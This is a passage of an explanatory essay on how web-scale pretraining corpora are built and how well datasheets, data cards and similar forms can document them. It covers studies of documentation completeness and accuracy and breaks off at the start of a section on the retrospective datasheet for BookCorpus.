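# Datasheets, data cards and the limits of documenting web-scale training data

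## What is a pretraining corpus?

A pretraining corpus is the text, mostly from the web, that a developer uses for the first stage of training a language model. A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. During pretraining, software runs the corpus through the model, compares the model's estimates with the text that actually follows, and adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to slightly improve its estimates. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach back to statistical models of the 1990s, which predicted a word from the few words before it.

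Nobody has to label the text beforehand, so a corpus can be very large and can contain things that no one involved has looked at. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on much smaller sets of examples that show how it should respond.

### Tokens and documents

Models take in text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Its vocabulary is based on how often chunks of text occur, and typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 entries (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*).

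The usual rule of thumb is that a token is about three quarters of an English word, but the ratio varies with the text and the tokenizer. *Diffract* (2026), a study of how models adapt to new domains, lists one selection of web pages at 752 billion tokens and 670 billion words, or nearly nine tenths of a word per token. Two corpora of "ten trillion tokens" may therefore hold different amounts of text, so careful developers state which tokenizer they used for the count. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, reports a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens as counted by the model's own tokenizer.

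A document is whatever the makers of a corpus treat as one item, such as the text of a web page, a scientific paper, a file of program code or an encyclopedia article. Most documents are short. In *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual collection of web text, the average English document is about 900 tokens long. Document boundaries matter more for record-keeping than for training. For *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small open model, the training software joins documents end to end with a separator between them and cuts the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. A model has "read" a document only in the sense that the document's tokens passed through the model in such windows during training.

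### How large corpora are

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the usual size of a training set between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Among recent models, the corpus in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) has about 10.6 trillion tokens, and the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, has 23.8 trillion, which is above that range.

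A corpus's token count can mean the amount of unique text collected or the amount used in training, including repeats. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens come from 13.7 trillion unique ones because the developers ran much of the text through the model more than once. Code got 2.32 passes on average and English web text got 1.51. Text in languages other than English got 0.71, so some of what the developers had collected and cleaned never reached the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, describes a similar difference. The developers assembled a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and trained on a mix of 5.93 trillion, repeating the pages they rated best up to seven times.

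At three quarters of a word per token, Olmo 3's mix of 5.93 trillion tokens contains about 4.4 trillion words. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute. Someone who read at that speed for eight hours every day would need roughly 107,000 years to finish. The estimate is crude, because a tenth of the mix is code or mathematics, which nobody reads that fast, but no correction would make the mix short enough for a team of reviewers to read. What people know about a corpus of this size comes from software that processed it or from small samples.

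### What goes into one

*Datasets for Large Language Models* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sorts the contents of general corpora into eight classes: web pages, collections of ordinary language such as newspapers, books, academic material, code, parallel texts (the same passage in two languages), social media and encyclopedias. Web pages are the most common, and most of them come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives billions of public pages. Its crawler does not log in to sites, so the archive is missing much of social media.

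Three other kinds of text fall outside those eight classes. Some commercial developers license text from publishers and other owners, and some use people's conversations with their products. The third kind is synthetic data, which is text generated by another model or program. Mellum2's code, for instance, includes generated questions and answers, code reviews and translations between programming languages. Olmo 3's developers kept synthetic text out of the main mix and used it in a short stage afterward, where it made up more than half of about 100 billion tokens. That stage still comes before fine-tuning, so its text is also part of the pretraining corpus.

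The main Olmo 3 mix breaks down as follows.

| Source | Tokens | Documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 4.51 trillion | 3.15 billion | 76.1% |
| Scientific PDFs | 805 billion | 83.8 million | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 409 billion | 526 million | 6.89% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 152 billion | 95.5 million | 2.56% |
| Papers from arXiv, with their formulas | 50.8 billion | 9.10 million | 0.86% |
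| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.51 billion | 4.24 million | 0.04% |
| Total | 5.93 trillion | 3.87 billion | 100% |

Other developers define these categories differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 35% English web text, 5% web text in other languages, 35.5% code and 23.9% science and technical material, but its code and science categories include web pages about those subjects. Adding up only the two web categories would therefore underestimate how much of the corpus came from the web.

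### Aggregate descriptions and item-level records

The table above is an aggregate description, meaning that it describes the corpus as a whole. Sources, shares, sizes, cutoff dates and accounts of filters are all aggregate information. Datasheets and data cards, the standard forms for describing a dataset, contain mostly this kind of information. An item-level record describes each document, with details such as the address it came from, its crawl date and its filter scores.

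Developers need records about individual documents to build a corpus. After removing exact copies, Reflection's staff attached quality signals and classifier scores to each of the remaining 97 billion web documents. The Allen Institute's software gave every web document one of 24 topics and a quality score, which split the pool into 480 bins. Developers usually publish totals in their technical reports and less often publish the records themselves. Oepen and colleagues do publish theirs, in a release of some 50 terabytes in about 3,000 files. It includes labels for each document, such as an estimate of text quality and flags for personal information.

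Oepen and colleagues also described their collection in aggregate, based on manual inspection. Fluent speakers of 23 languages read random samples, averaging 348 documents per language, and marked documents that contained pornography, garbled text or the wrong language. For English, they estimated with 95% confidence that between 0% and 2% of documents were pornographic. The English part of the collection has about 18 billion documents, so the upper end of that interval allows for 360 million pornographic ones. The estimate is a good measure of overall quality, but it gives very little information about whether the collection contains a given page.

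Item-level records are also limited, because a label such as "Science and Technology" covers both a school worksheet and a laboratory manual. To learn what a document says, someone has to examine its text. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did this in *NanoKnow* for a public corpus of 97 million educational web pages, to find out which of about 14,000 quiz-style questions had answers in it. They built a search index of the full text (326 gigabytes, about twice the size of the corpus), retrieved the hundred best matches for each question, and searched those for the answer word for word. A language model then checked whether the passage really answered the question. For one of the two question sets, 73.9% of questions passed the word match and 66.2% also passed the language model's check. Each document that passed has an identifier, such as shard_00151_20323, that points to one row of one file.

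Even with every page available, finding out whether a corpus covered a topic required a search engine and a judgement about meaning. This method would have missed any answer that fell outside the first hundred matches or used different words.

### Hazardous and obscure content

Hazardous content is text that could help someone cause serious harm, or that is illegal to hold. Examples include instructions for building a bomb and a working program for breaking into a hospital's computers. Obscure content is text on topics so rare in a corpus that no summary would mention them, such as the rules of a village chess club or the repair log of a single lighthouse.

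Almost all obscure content is harmless, and plenty of hazardous content is common enough for a summary to mention. Text that is both obscure and hazardous is harder to document, such as an old technical report on an unusual poison that a few hundred web pages quote. If 500 documents in the Olmo 3 mix dealt with it, they would be one document in 7.7 million. The smallest row of the table, which rounds to 0.04%, has more than eight thousand times as many.

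A developer may want to know whether a model was trained on text about a particular dangerous subject. If they are building a product on somebody else's model, a page describing the corpus is often the only information available. Barolo notes that companies that keep their models private usually give a cutoff date, a token count or the main sources, and that releasing a model's parameters for download does not mean releasing its data.

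The developer can answer some questions quickly from the page. Olmo 3's web text stops at the end of December 2024, so a discovery first published in 2025 cannot be in it. The cutoff date doesn't help with a topic that has been on the public web for years, so the developer has to reason from the sources, their shares of the corpus and the filters.

This matters for AI safety because developers may be surprised by what their models have learned. Zhao and colleagues describe abilities that appear in large models without a settled explanation, and note that industry seldom reveals how it collected and cleaned the training data. If documentation showed that a model was trained on hazardous material, its developer would know what to test for before releasing it.

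### Reading and learning

A model may not learn a fact that appears in its training data. Gu and colleagues tested small models on questions whose answers they had found in the exact corpus used to train those models. Models with 561 million parameters got almost none right, while models with about 2 billion gave the exact answer to between 11% and 25%, depending on the model and the question set. These larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in over fifty documents as when it appeared in five or fewer.

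*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) planted invented facts in a corpus at different rates and tested a 360-million-parameter model on them. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times a fact appeared, so each doubling raised accuracy by about the same amount. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) likewise reports that a model is more likely to learn facts that texts mention often, and often fails to learn rare ones.

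Obscurity therefore gives some protection, but it is hard to say how much for the largest models. The experiments that counted exposures used models hundreds of times smaller than Beam, and in Gu and colleagues' tests, bigger models retained far more of the same text. Corpus documentation can help establish only whether the text was in the training data. Finding out what a model retained requires testing the model.

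## What do datasheets and data cards ask?

Researchers and companies have proposed several standard forms for describing a dataset. The best known is the datasheet, which answers a fixed list of questions about how people made a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. Later forms share much of this content and differ mainly in their intended readers, in how much of the description comes from measuring the data, and in whether software can read the result.

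### Datasheets

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea of a datasheet from the electronics industry, where every component comes with one giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended usage. They circulated a draft in March 2018, revised it over about two years and published the journal version in 2021. They tested their questions by filling in datasheets for two existing datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews, and then by giving the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies.

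The authors revised the questions after trials with product teams. Teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these were mixed in with the others than when they had their own section, so the authors spread them out. They also reworded questions that invited a bare yes or no. After lawyers reviewed the draft, the authors replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones that dataset creators could answer without making legal judgements.

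A datasheet has two main audiences, the people who create a dataset and the people who use it. It is meant to make creators think about what they are doing, so they should read most of the questions before they collect anything. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets for the same reason. For users, a datasheet is meant to help them choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. Gebru and colleagues also had in mind journalists, policy makers and the people described in the data.

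The questions fall into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset. There are fifty questions, not counting the "Any other comments?" at the end of each group. An "instance" is one item in the dataset, such as a document, a photograph or a person.

| Group | Questions | Examples, in shortened form |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Why did the creators make the dataset? Who funded it? |
| Composition | 15 | How many instances are there? Is the dataset a sample, and does it represent the larger set? Does it contain errors or duplicates? |
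| Collection process | 11 | What tools did the collectors use? Did an ethics board review the work? Did people know about the collection? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | Did the creators keep the raw data? Is their cleaning software available? |
| Uses | 5 | What have people used the dataset for? Are there tasks it does not suit? |
| Distribution | 6 | What licence applies? Do export controls cover the dataset or individual instances? |
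| Maintenance | 7 | Who hosts the dataset? Is there a list of known errors? Will there be updates? |

Nine of the questions apply only to datasets that relate to people. Gebru and colleagues count any text that people wrote as relating to people, so the makers of a web corpus cannot skip them.

None of the fifty questions is about dangerous technical information. One covers material that might offend, threaten or cause anxiety if viewed directly, but a dry laboratory report on an unusual poison would upset few readers. The question about export controls comes closest, because some governments restrict the export of technical information about weapons, and the question also covers individual instances. But the makers of a web corpus could answer it only if they already knew which documents they had.

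### Who wrote the text, and who labelled it

A datasheet can describe any kind of data. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed a form specifically for collections of speech and writing. They modelled it on the practice in psychology and medicine of reporting standard facts about the people studied.

Data statements address the concern that software trained on one group's language may fail on another's. In a hypothetical example, a hospital in Abuja adopts an American program that scans tweets for signs of an outbreak. The component that identifies each tweet's language was trained on carefully edited American and British text. It rejects most tweets from Abuja as "not English", and the hospital's doctors order unnecessary tests. If the component had come with a data statement, staff could have noticed the mismatch before relying on the program.

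A data statement covers the reasons for selecting the texts, the variety of language, and the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of the writers or speakers. It gives similar details for the annotators, who label the data. It also covers the setting in which people produced the language, its genre and topic, and the quality of any recordings. The long version goes in the dataset's own documentation, and a summary of 60 to 100 words goes in papers that use the dataset. The makers of a derived dataset should attach the statements for the datasets they drew on.

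Bender and Friedman consider the reasons for selecting texts especially important when a dataset is too large to inspect by hand. They accept that precise demographic information may be unavailable for web text. A data statement for a general web crawl would therefore contain little under the headings that most distinguish data statements from datasheets.

### Measurements, examples and known unknowns

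Both datasheets and data statements depend on people writing down what they know. In *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) proposed a form that software would partly fill in by analysing the data. In their seven-module prototype, people write the basic facts, the origin of the data and a description of each variable. Software produces simple statistics, plots of how pairs of variables relate, synthetic data from a statistical model of the dataset, and comparisons with outside data such as a census.

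The prototype described a table of drug companies' payments to doctors. Holland and colleagues restricted the work to tables of fewer than 10,000 rows, and extending it to web text would take more than extra computing power. Software can summarise a table directly because each column already has a meaning, such as an amount or a city. For web pages, somebody first has to decide what to measure and then build a classifier that can recognise it. Holland and colleagues also note that the more detailed modules reveal more about the underlying data, which gives a company with a private corpus a reason to leave them out.

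Google's Data Cards are shorter than datasheets and meant for readers with different levels of expertise. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes two years of developing them with 12 teams at the company, which produced 22 cards. The template covers 31 themes and breaks each into questions at three levels of detail, called telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. For sensitive information about people, the telescope question is whether the dataset contains any. The periscope question is whether the team collected it on purpose or whether someone could infer it from the rest of the data. The microscope question is why the team included it and how that affects the dataset's use. Software can often answer periscope questions, but only the people involved can answer microscope questions, because these concern decisions and assumptions that aren't recorded in the data.

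The template also has space for examples of typical and outlying items. These could help a reader more than any summary, but they work best for small datasets. Obscure documents are outliers by definition, and a corpus's makers can show only the outliers they have found.

Data Cards also include what is not known about a dataset. Participants in the studies behind Data Cards said that "known unknowns" mattered as much to their decisions as known facts. One card described images in which annotators had marked people's apparent age, and nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". Reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. The team then found that high rates were normal for this kind of dataset, and that 30% of the boxes drawn around people covered less than 1% of the image, which helped explain the rate. They added a section about box sizes to the card.

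### Cards and files that software can read

Dataset cards on Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of models and datasets, are easier to produce. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*, the card is the README file in a dataset's folder, which the site displays on the dataset's main page. A block at the top lists the language, licence and tags in a fixed format, which the site's search filters use, and the rest is ordinary text.

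Hugging Face supplies a template with headings for who curated and funded the dataset, its suitable and unsuitable uses, its structure, and how the source data was collected. The words "More Information Needed" appear under each heading until someone replaces them. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei et al., 2021) describes the work behind the company's templates and the difficulty of designing them for people with varied backgrounds, skills and incentives. The cards add few new questions, but they appear beside the data, where anyone about to download it will see them.

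Software can read the top of a dataset card but can do little with the prose below. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a four-layer format in which the whole description is machine-readable. The metadata layer gives the name, licence and version. The resource layer lists the files, and the structure layer specifies how their contents fit together into records. The semantic layer describes what the parts mean, such as which records are for training and which are for testing. A program can use such a file to find a dataset, check its licence and load it.

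An extension to Croissant covers matters from datasheets and Data Cards, such as collection methods, annotators and personal information. These proved harder to describe consistently than licences. In a trial, nine volunteers described ten well-known datasets, and the similarity of their wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.74 for licences and 0.29 for annotators' demographics. The low score was partly because the datasets' documentation often lacked the information or made it hard to find. The volunteers came from Croissant's developer community, so outsiders might have found the task harder still.

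MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium that maintains Croissant, has since announced version 1.1, which can record where a dataset, a file or a single record came from, which processing steps it went through, and which people or programs were responsible. The other forms do not ask for item-level records.

MLCommons reports that 700,000 datasets now carry Croissant metadata, but not how many use the new fields, or use them for individual records. It names Common Crawl as an adopter of version 1.1, but in the same announcement lists it among the data companies where there is "growing community interest" in similar standards, so it is unclear how far Common Crawl has adopted the standard.

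### Six questions put to two datasets

The same datasheet question can get very different answers depending on the size of the dataset. A laboratory might build a small dataset by searching a social network for certain words, saving 10,000 public posts of up to 140 characters and hiring people to label each one as abusive or not. A large dataset might be a crawl of several billion web pages that software has cleaned and filtered.

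The makers of a small dataset do not know everything about it either. Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for an existing collection of labels on about 19,000 tweets. It gives the ages, native languages and income levels of the 16 expert annotators, but only the countries of the 1,065 crowdworkers. Nobody had contacted the people behind the more than 1,500 accounts that posted the tweets, so the statement gives only impressions of their age and ethnicity.

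The table lists answers to six datasheet questions for the posts and the crawl. The answers for the posts are invented but realistic. Those for the crawl are inferred from how crawling works, and a developer with unusually good records could give better answers to some of the questions.

| Question | 10,000 labelled posts | Billions of crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| What does an instance represent? | One post from one account | **Mixed.** An article, a shop listing, a forum thread by forty people, or a menu that the software failed to strip out |
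| Who collected the data, and how much did they earn? | Two researchers on salaries ran the searches, and annotators earned a fixed fee per post | Salaried engineers ran the crawler and wrote the filters. **Unknown:** who wrote the pages |
| When did the collection take place, and does that match when people wrote the text? | Over one month. Each post carries its own date | The crawler logs the date of each visit. **Unknown:** when people wrote most of the pages |
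| Did the people concerned consent? | The annotators did. The writers did not, because nobody asked them | **Mixed.** Hardly any writers received a request, but some had published under licences that allow reuse |
| Does it contain offensive material? | Yes. Annotators marked 3,100 posts as abusive | **Yes, probably,** in an amount that the makers can only estimate |
| Does it contain confidential material? | No. The researchers read every post | **Yes, probably.** People post leaked files and private messages on public sites, but nobody knows which pages have them |

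The answers about the posts are all definite, though some are unflattering. Ten thousand short posts come to perhaps 250,000 words, which one person could read in about 18 hours at the speed Brysbaert estimated. The researchers can therefore check the posts for confidential material and report that there is none. The makers of the crawl cannot rule out any kind of content, because they would have to check every page to be sure.

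The answer "Yes, probably" is honest, but it is equally true of every large web crawl, so it does not help anyone choose between two corpora or decide what to test a model for. An estimated rate, such as the one Oepen and colleagues gave for pornography, is more useful, but sampling works only for fairly common material. Reviewers sampling the Olmo 3 mix at random would have to read millions of documents to find one about the poison in the earlier example.

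At web scale, questions about process are much easier to answer than questions about content. A team makes roughly the same number of decisions about sources and filters whether the dataset has ten thousand items or ten billion, and it can write all of them down. The datasheet for a crawl can therefore be long, careful and accurate but include very little about what is on the pages.

Gebru and colleagues expected some gaps. Their example datasheet for the film reviews answers some questions with "Unknown", and they recommend answering as many questions as possible rather than giving up on the form. That advice is sensible for a small dataset with a few missing facts, but in a crawl the gaps cluster in the questions about the content and the people who wrote it.

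### Does the comparison with electronics hold?

Gebru and colleagues write that a component's datasheet describes its operating characteristics, test results and recommended usage, while a dataset's datasheet describes its motivation, composition, collection process and recommended uses. Only recommended use is on both lists. Holland and colleagues, describing the 2018 draft, mention test results among the contents, but none of the seven groups of questions in the later version is for them.

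The datasheet for a temperature sensor states how far its readings may be off at a given supply voltage and temperature range. An engineer can buy the sensor, repeat the test and complain if the result differs. A dataset's datasheet mostly covers the data's origin and purpose. Thirty-five of its fifty questions fall outside the composition group, and several within that group ask for a description rather than a measurement.

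One reason for the difference is that a dataset has an effect only when someone trains a model on it. That effect depends on the model, as Gu and colleagues found when they compared models of different sizes. Any "stated conditions" would have to include the model's size, the other data in the mix and the number of passes over the data.

Manufacturers can also test a few sensors from a production line and apply the results to the rest, because they make the units to be alike. Web pages differ from one another, so checking a sample does not show what the others contain.

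The comparison still works as an argument about professional habits. Engineers expect a datasheet with even the simplest component, and Gebru and colleagues wanted people who work with data to expect one with a dataset. Origin and intent are also worth recording because nobody can measure them afterwards. Pushkarna and colleagues designed Data Cards to hold context that readers cannot infer from the data. For example, analysing a web page's text would not reveal who paid for the crawl or why the developers chose a particular filter.

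Developers could make dataset documentation more like an electronics datasheet by adding measurements, such as classifier counts for chosen subjects, error rates for their filters on a test set, or the scores of a small model trained on the corpus under stated conditions. These would cover only what somebody thought to measure. A sensor's datasheet has the same limitation, but it rarely matters because buyers want the sensor for the properties listed. A developer worried about hazardous and obscure text usually wants to know about a subject that the corpus's makers never considered.

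## Do people fill in the forms, and does it help?

A form can only change how people use a dataset if someone fills it in, the answers are correct, and readers act on them. Most research covers whether forms are filled in, because it is easy to count the sections of a card that contain text. Few researchers have compared the answers with the data, and there is little evidence on whether readers act on what they read.

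### How complete the forms are

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. About 42% had no card and another 27% had an empty one. The remaining 7,433, whose cards had text, accounted for 95% of downloads.

At the time, Hugging Face's suggested card had five sections, covering the dataset's description, its structure, its creation, considerations for using it, and additional information such as the licence. Yang and colleagues used software to look for the section titles and check for text beneath them. All five sections appeared in 86% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

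A section counted as complete even if it contained only one sentence. In the top 100 cards, the description and structure sections made up 36.2% and 33.6% of the text, while the considerations section, which covers social impact, biases and known limitations, made up 2.1%. Five people also gave 150 randomly chosen cards scores out of five. The average was 2.92 for the description of the dataset and 1.21 for the account of preprocessing, which a reader would need to work out what a filter had removed.

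In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first appeared in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin looked for specific facts instead of section titles. They checked the pages of 25 popular datasets from each of four sites (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI Machine Learning Repository) for a list of items drawn mainly from datasheets. Very few pages had more than half of the items.

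| Information on the dataset's page | Hugging Face (25 datasets) | All four sites (100 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks people have used the dataset for | 92% | 95% |
| Description of the instances | 100% | 92% |
| Licence and terms of use | 48% | 79% |
| Recommended uses | 56% | 62% |
| How people collected the data | 52% | 53% |
| When they collected it | 4% | 19% |
| Confidential material | 8% | 4% |
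| Offensive or threatening material, or bias | 12% | 3% |
| Uses to avoid | 8% | 2% |
| List of known errors | 0% | 0% |

The row on offensive material comes closest to covering hazardous content, and only three of the 100 pages included any information for it. Some of the other rows varied greatly by site. Every page on OpenML and UCI gave a licence, for example, while fewer than half of those on Hugging Face did. Rondina and colleagues attribute such gaps to the sites' page formats, since creators usually supplied the information that the format had a place for.

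Scientific papers about datasets contain more. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) compared 602 papers with the 30 fields of the Croissant format and found that they covered 19.2 fields on average. In the 102 papers that human annotators checked, 11.9% of the basic fields had no answer, compared with 35.6% of the "responsible AI" fields, which include collection methods and personal information.

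More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but Rondina and colleagues almost never found a list of uses to avoid. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because they cover different topics and a paper has more room than a web page. The 90% figure is less certain, because it relies on unchecked records that a language model produced for 500 of the papers.

Conferences can require documentation, but hosting sites usually don't. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required responsible-AI metadata with every dataset submitted in 2026. That should get more fields filled in, but the extra work is not trivial. Arda and colleagues cite a survey after the 2025 conference in which 16% of authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting their data and generating the metadata.

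### Why people leave sections blank

Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*. The company's existing documentation was mostly ad hoc. The participants wanted forms that suited their projects, fitted into their existing tools and were automated as much as possible. They often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know.

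The interviewees also did not connect the questions with responsible AI, although Gebru and colleagues had meant them to make creators reflect. Interviews with fourteen people at one company cannot settle whether answering the questions reliably prompts that reflection, but these suggest it does not.

Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners in a range of organisations for *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*. They concluded that an organisation has to decide why it is documenting, what to document and how before it can establish a dependable practice.

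The people who design the forms may be part of the problem. Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Repair*, reviewed 59 publications that proposed, extended or evaluated documentation tools. They identified four patterns that may hold back adoption:

- The designers do not define clearly what value documentation has.
- They design tools without a particular setting in mind, often from their own needs instead of the users'.
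- They do not address the labour involved, and even automated tools create work for someone.
- They leave integration with existing systems and rules as future work.

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues recommend making institutions, instead of individuals, responsible for documentation. Rondina and colleagues' comparison of the four sites fits this recommendation, because a site's format seems to have influenced what thousands of creators wrote down. The comparison is weaker evidence for harder questions, because a site can require a licence, which creators can look up or choose, but can't ensure they know whether their data includes confidential material.

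### Whether the answers are correct

These audits provide little evidence about accuracy. Rondina and colleagues tested only whether information was present, and describe completeness as a first step towards judging other qualities such as correctness. Arda and colleagues' annotators compared each metadata entry with the paper it came from, but not with the dataset. If a paper wrongly stated that a corpus contained no personal information, an entry repeating that claim would still count as correct.

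For some fields, it is unclear what a correct answer would be. Arda and colleagues scored annotators' agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The score for "publisher" was −0.09. Some annotators took the word to mean the site that hosted the dataset, while others took it to mean the conference or the authors' employer.

Good examples of documentation have problems too. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, selected ten datasheets and ten model cards (the equivalent document for a trained model) as good examples, to check whether software engineers could turn the text into specifications. Much of it was useful for this, but the documents were repetitive and varied widely in detail. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations,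 which found that documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

To test a card's accuracy properly, someone would have to check its statements against the data. For a web corpus, that may take more work than writing the card did.

### Whether datasheets change what readers do

The most direct evidence is an experiment in Boyd's 2020 dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. The experiment was also published as a journal article in 2021. Boyd gave machine-learning engineers a problem to solve and an unfamiliar set of training data for facial recognition. Some also received a datasheet. The engineers thought aloud as they worked, so Boyd could record when they first noticed an ethical issue and how they reasoned about it.

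Engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one. They also relied on it heavily when working out the details of those issues, such as who might be affected. This is good evidence that a datasheet can help a reader who has never seen the data.

Boyd divides ethical sensitivity into recognising an issue, understanding it in detail, and judging what to do. Her main findings about datasheets concern the first two. An engineer who notices a problem earlier has more time to act on it, but may still use the data because there is no alternative or because a manager has already decided. Researchers would need to follow real projects to see whether teams with datasheets chose different data or used it differently.

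People sometimes cite download figures as evidence that documentation matters. Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card. When they deleted the section on how to use the dataset from cards that had one, predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. They did not test the edited cards on users of the site, so this is only a change in the model's estimate. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found a similar association among 66,909 models on Hugging Face, where popular models had longer cards with more code examples.

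Popularity could just as easily lead to better documentation, because creators have more reason to maintain a card that thousands of people read. Large organisations may also produce both popular releases and long cards. Even if good cards attract users, download counts do not show whether those users chose more suitable data.

### Cards that language models write

Creators added more than 32,000 datasets a month to Hugging Face in 2025, according to Arda and colleagues. Few of these creators are likely to write a thorough dataset card unaided, so several groups have tested whether a language model can write one from a paper and other files.

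Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that fill in the forms, using their set of papers. The systems did well on facts already stated in the papers, but all were much less reliable on the long responsible-AI answers, which require combining information from different parts of a paper. The best system read the whole paper once and filled in every field in a single pass, beating more elaborate systems that divided the work into steps.

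In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) generated cards for 48 models and found that 26 cards were entirely correct. Most of the others had only minor errors. Of the files they supplied, the paper about the model had the greatest influence on quality. The cards resembled the human-written originals least in sections that required interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations.

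In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 2,541 model and data cards and found that cards with more fields filled in tended to stick less closely to the source evidence. Three models also wrote very similar text under "Ethical Considerations". Zhang and colleagues attribute the similarity mostly to a shortage of evidence, so agreement between models is not a sign that the answer is right.

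A generated card can contain only what its sources contain. Arda and colleagues rightly told their systems to leave a field empty if the paper did not cover it. A system that read the *Olmo 3* report could produce an accurate card with the corpus's sources, token counts and cutoff date, but the card could not show whether the corpus had 500 documents about an unusual poison, because the people who wrote the report did not know.

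A language model could instead label the text in the corpus, or in a sample of it, but like any other measurement this would cover only the subjects someone had asked about.

Automatic drafting is probably worthwhile for the many datasets that would otherwise have an empty card, especially if the creator reviews the draft. But it weakens the argument that writing a datasheet makes creators think. It also makes completeness a worse measure of quality, because an audit that counts filled sections would give a high score to a card full of plausible sentences that nobody had checked.

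### What the evidence covers

Almost all of this evidence concerns small or medium-sized datasets. The engineers in Boyd's study worked with photographs of faces, and the datasheets that Peng and colleagues read described datasets of things like chest X-rays and film reviews. The best-documented dataset in Rondina and colleagues' audit was a collection of about 300,000 news articles. Only 14 of the 100 datasets they audited were samples or reductions of a larger set, as every web corpus is. Yang and colleagues may have included some web corpora among their 7,433 cards, but they compared cards mainly by downloads rather than dataset size.

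Boyd's result may therefore not carry over to web corpora. Her engineers had a datasheet for a collection of photographs that its makers could describe in some detail. If many answers in a web corpus's datasheet amount to "Yes, probably", an engineer may notice that personal information or offensive text is a possible problem, but will struggle to work out the details.

None of these studies tested whether a card helps a reader predict what specific material a dataset contains. Researchers could test this on a corpus that anyone can download. They would ask two groups of engineers to estimate how likely the corpus is to cover each of a few hundred topics, some common and some obscure. One group would have the corpus's documentation and the other only its name and size. The researchers would then search the full text, as Gu and colleagues did for quiz questions, and compare the results with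 the estimates.

The card would probably help with broad subjects, since a corpus that is 14% scientific papers is likely to cover most branches of chemistry. It might help much less with obscure subjects. The experiment would show how rare a subject has to be before reading the card is no better than guessing.

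## What did late documentation of BookCorpus, C4 and the Pile find?

In 2021 and early 2022, researchers published detailed documentation for three corpora that were already in circulation: BookCorpus, a collection of self-published ebooks; C4, a filtered web crawl; and the Pile, a mixture of 22 datasets. The BookCorpus and Pile documents are retrospective datasheets, which are written after a dataset's release, often by people who didn't collect the data.

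The three corpora are now mostly of historical interest. The largest, the Pile, has about 300 billion tokens according to the review article *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). That is about a twentieth of the Olmo 3 mix. The three corpora are still useful evidence of what people can find out about a corpus after it is built, because researchers could check the text of each one.

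### BookCorpus

A team from the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created BookCorpus by downloading free ebooks from Smashwords, a self-publishing site. They used the books to train software to match lines of film dialogue with the right passages of novels, and presented the work in December 2015. They described the data in a short paragraph and six statistics. The description gave the number of books (11,038), the minimum length (20,000 words) and the size of three of the 16 genres.

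OpenAI used BookCorpus to train its first GPT model in 2018. Google used it to train BERT, which by 2021 was helping to answer almost every English query on its search engine. More than thirty influential language models were trained on BookCorpus, but it had no datasheet until May 2021, when Bandy and Vincent (2021) published one in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, using Gebru and colleagues' questions and several of their own.

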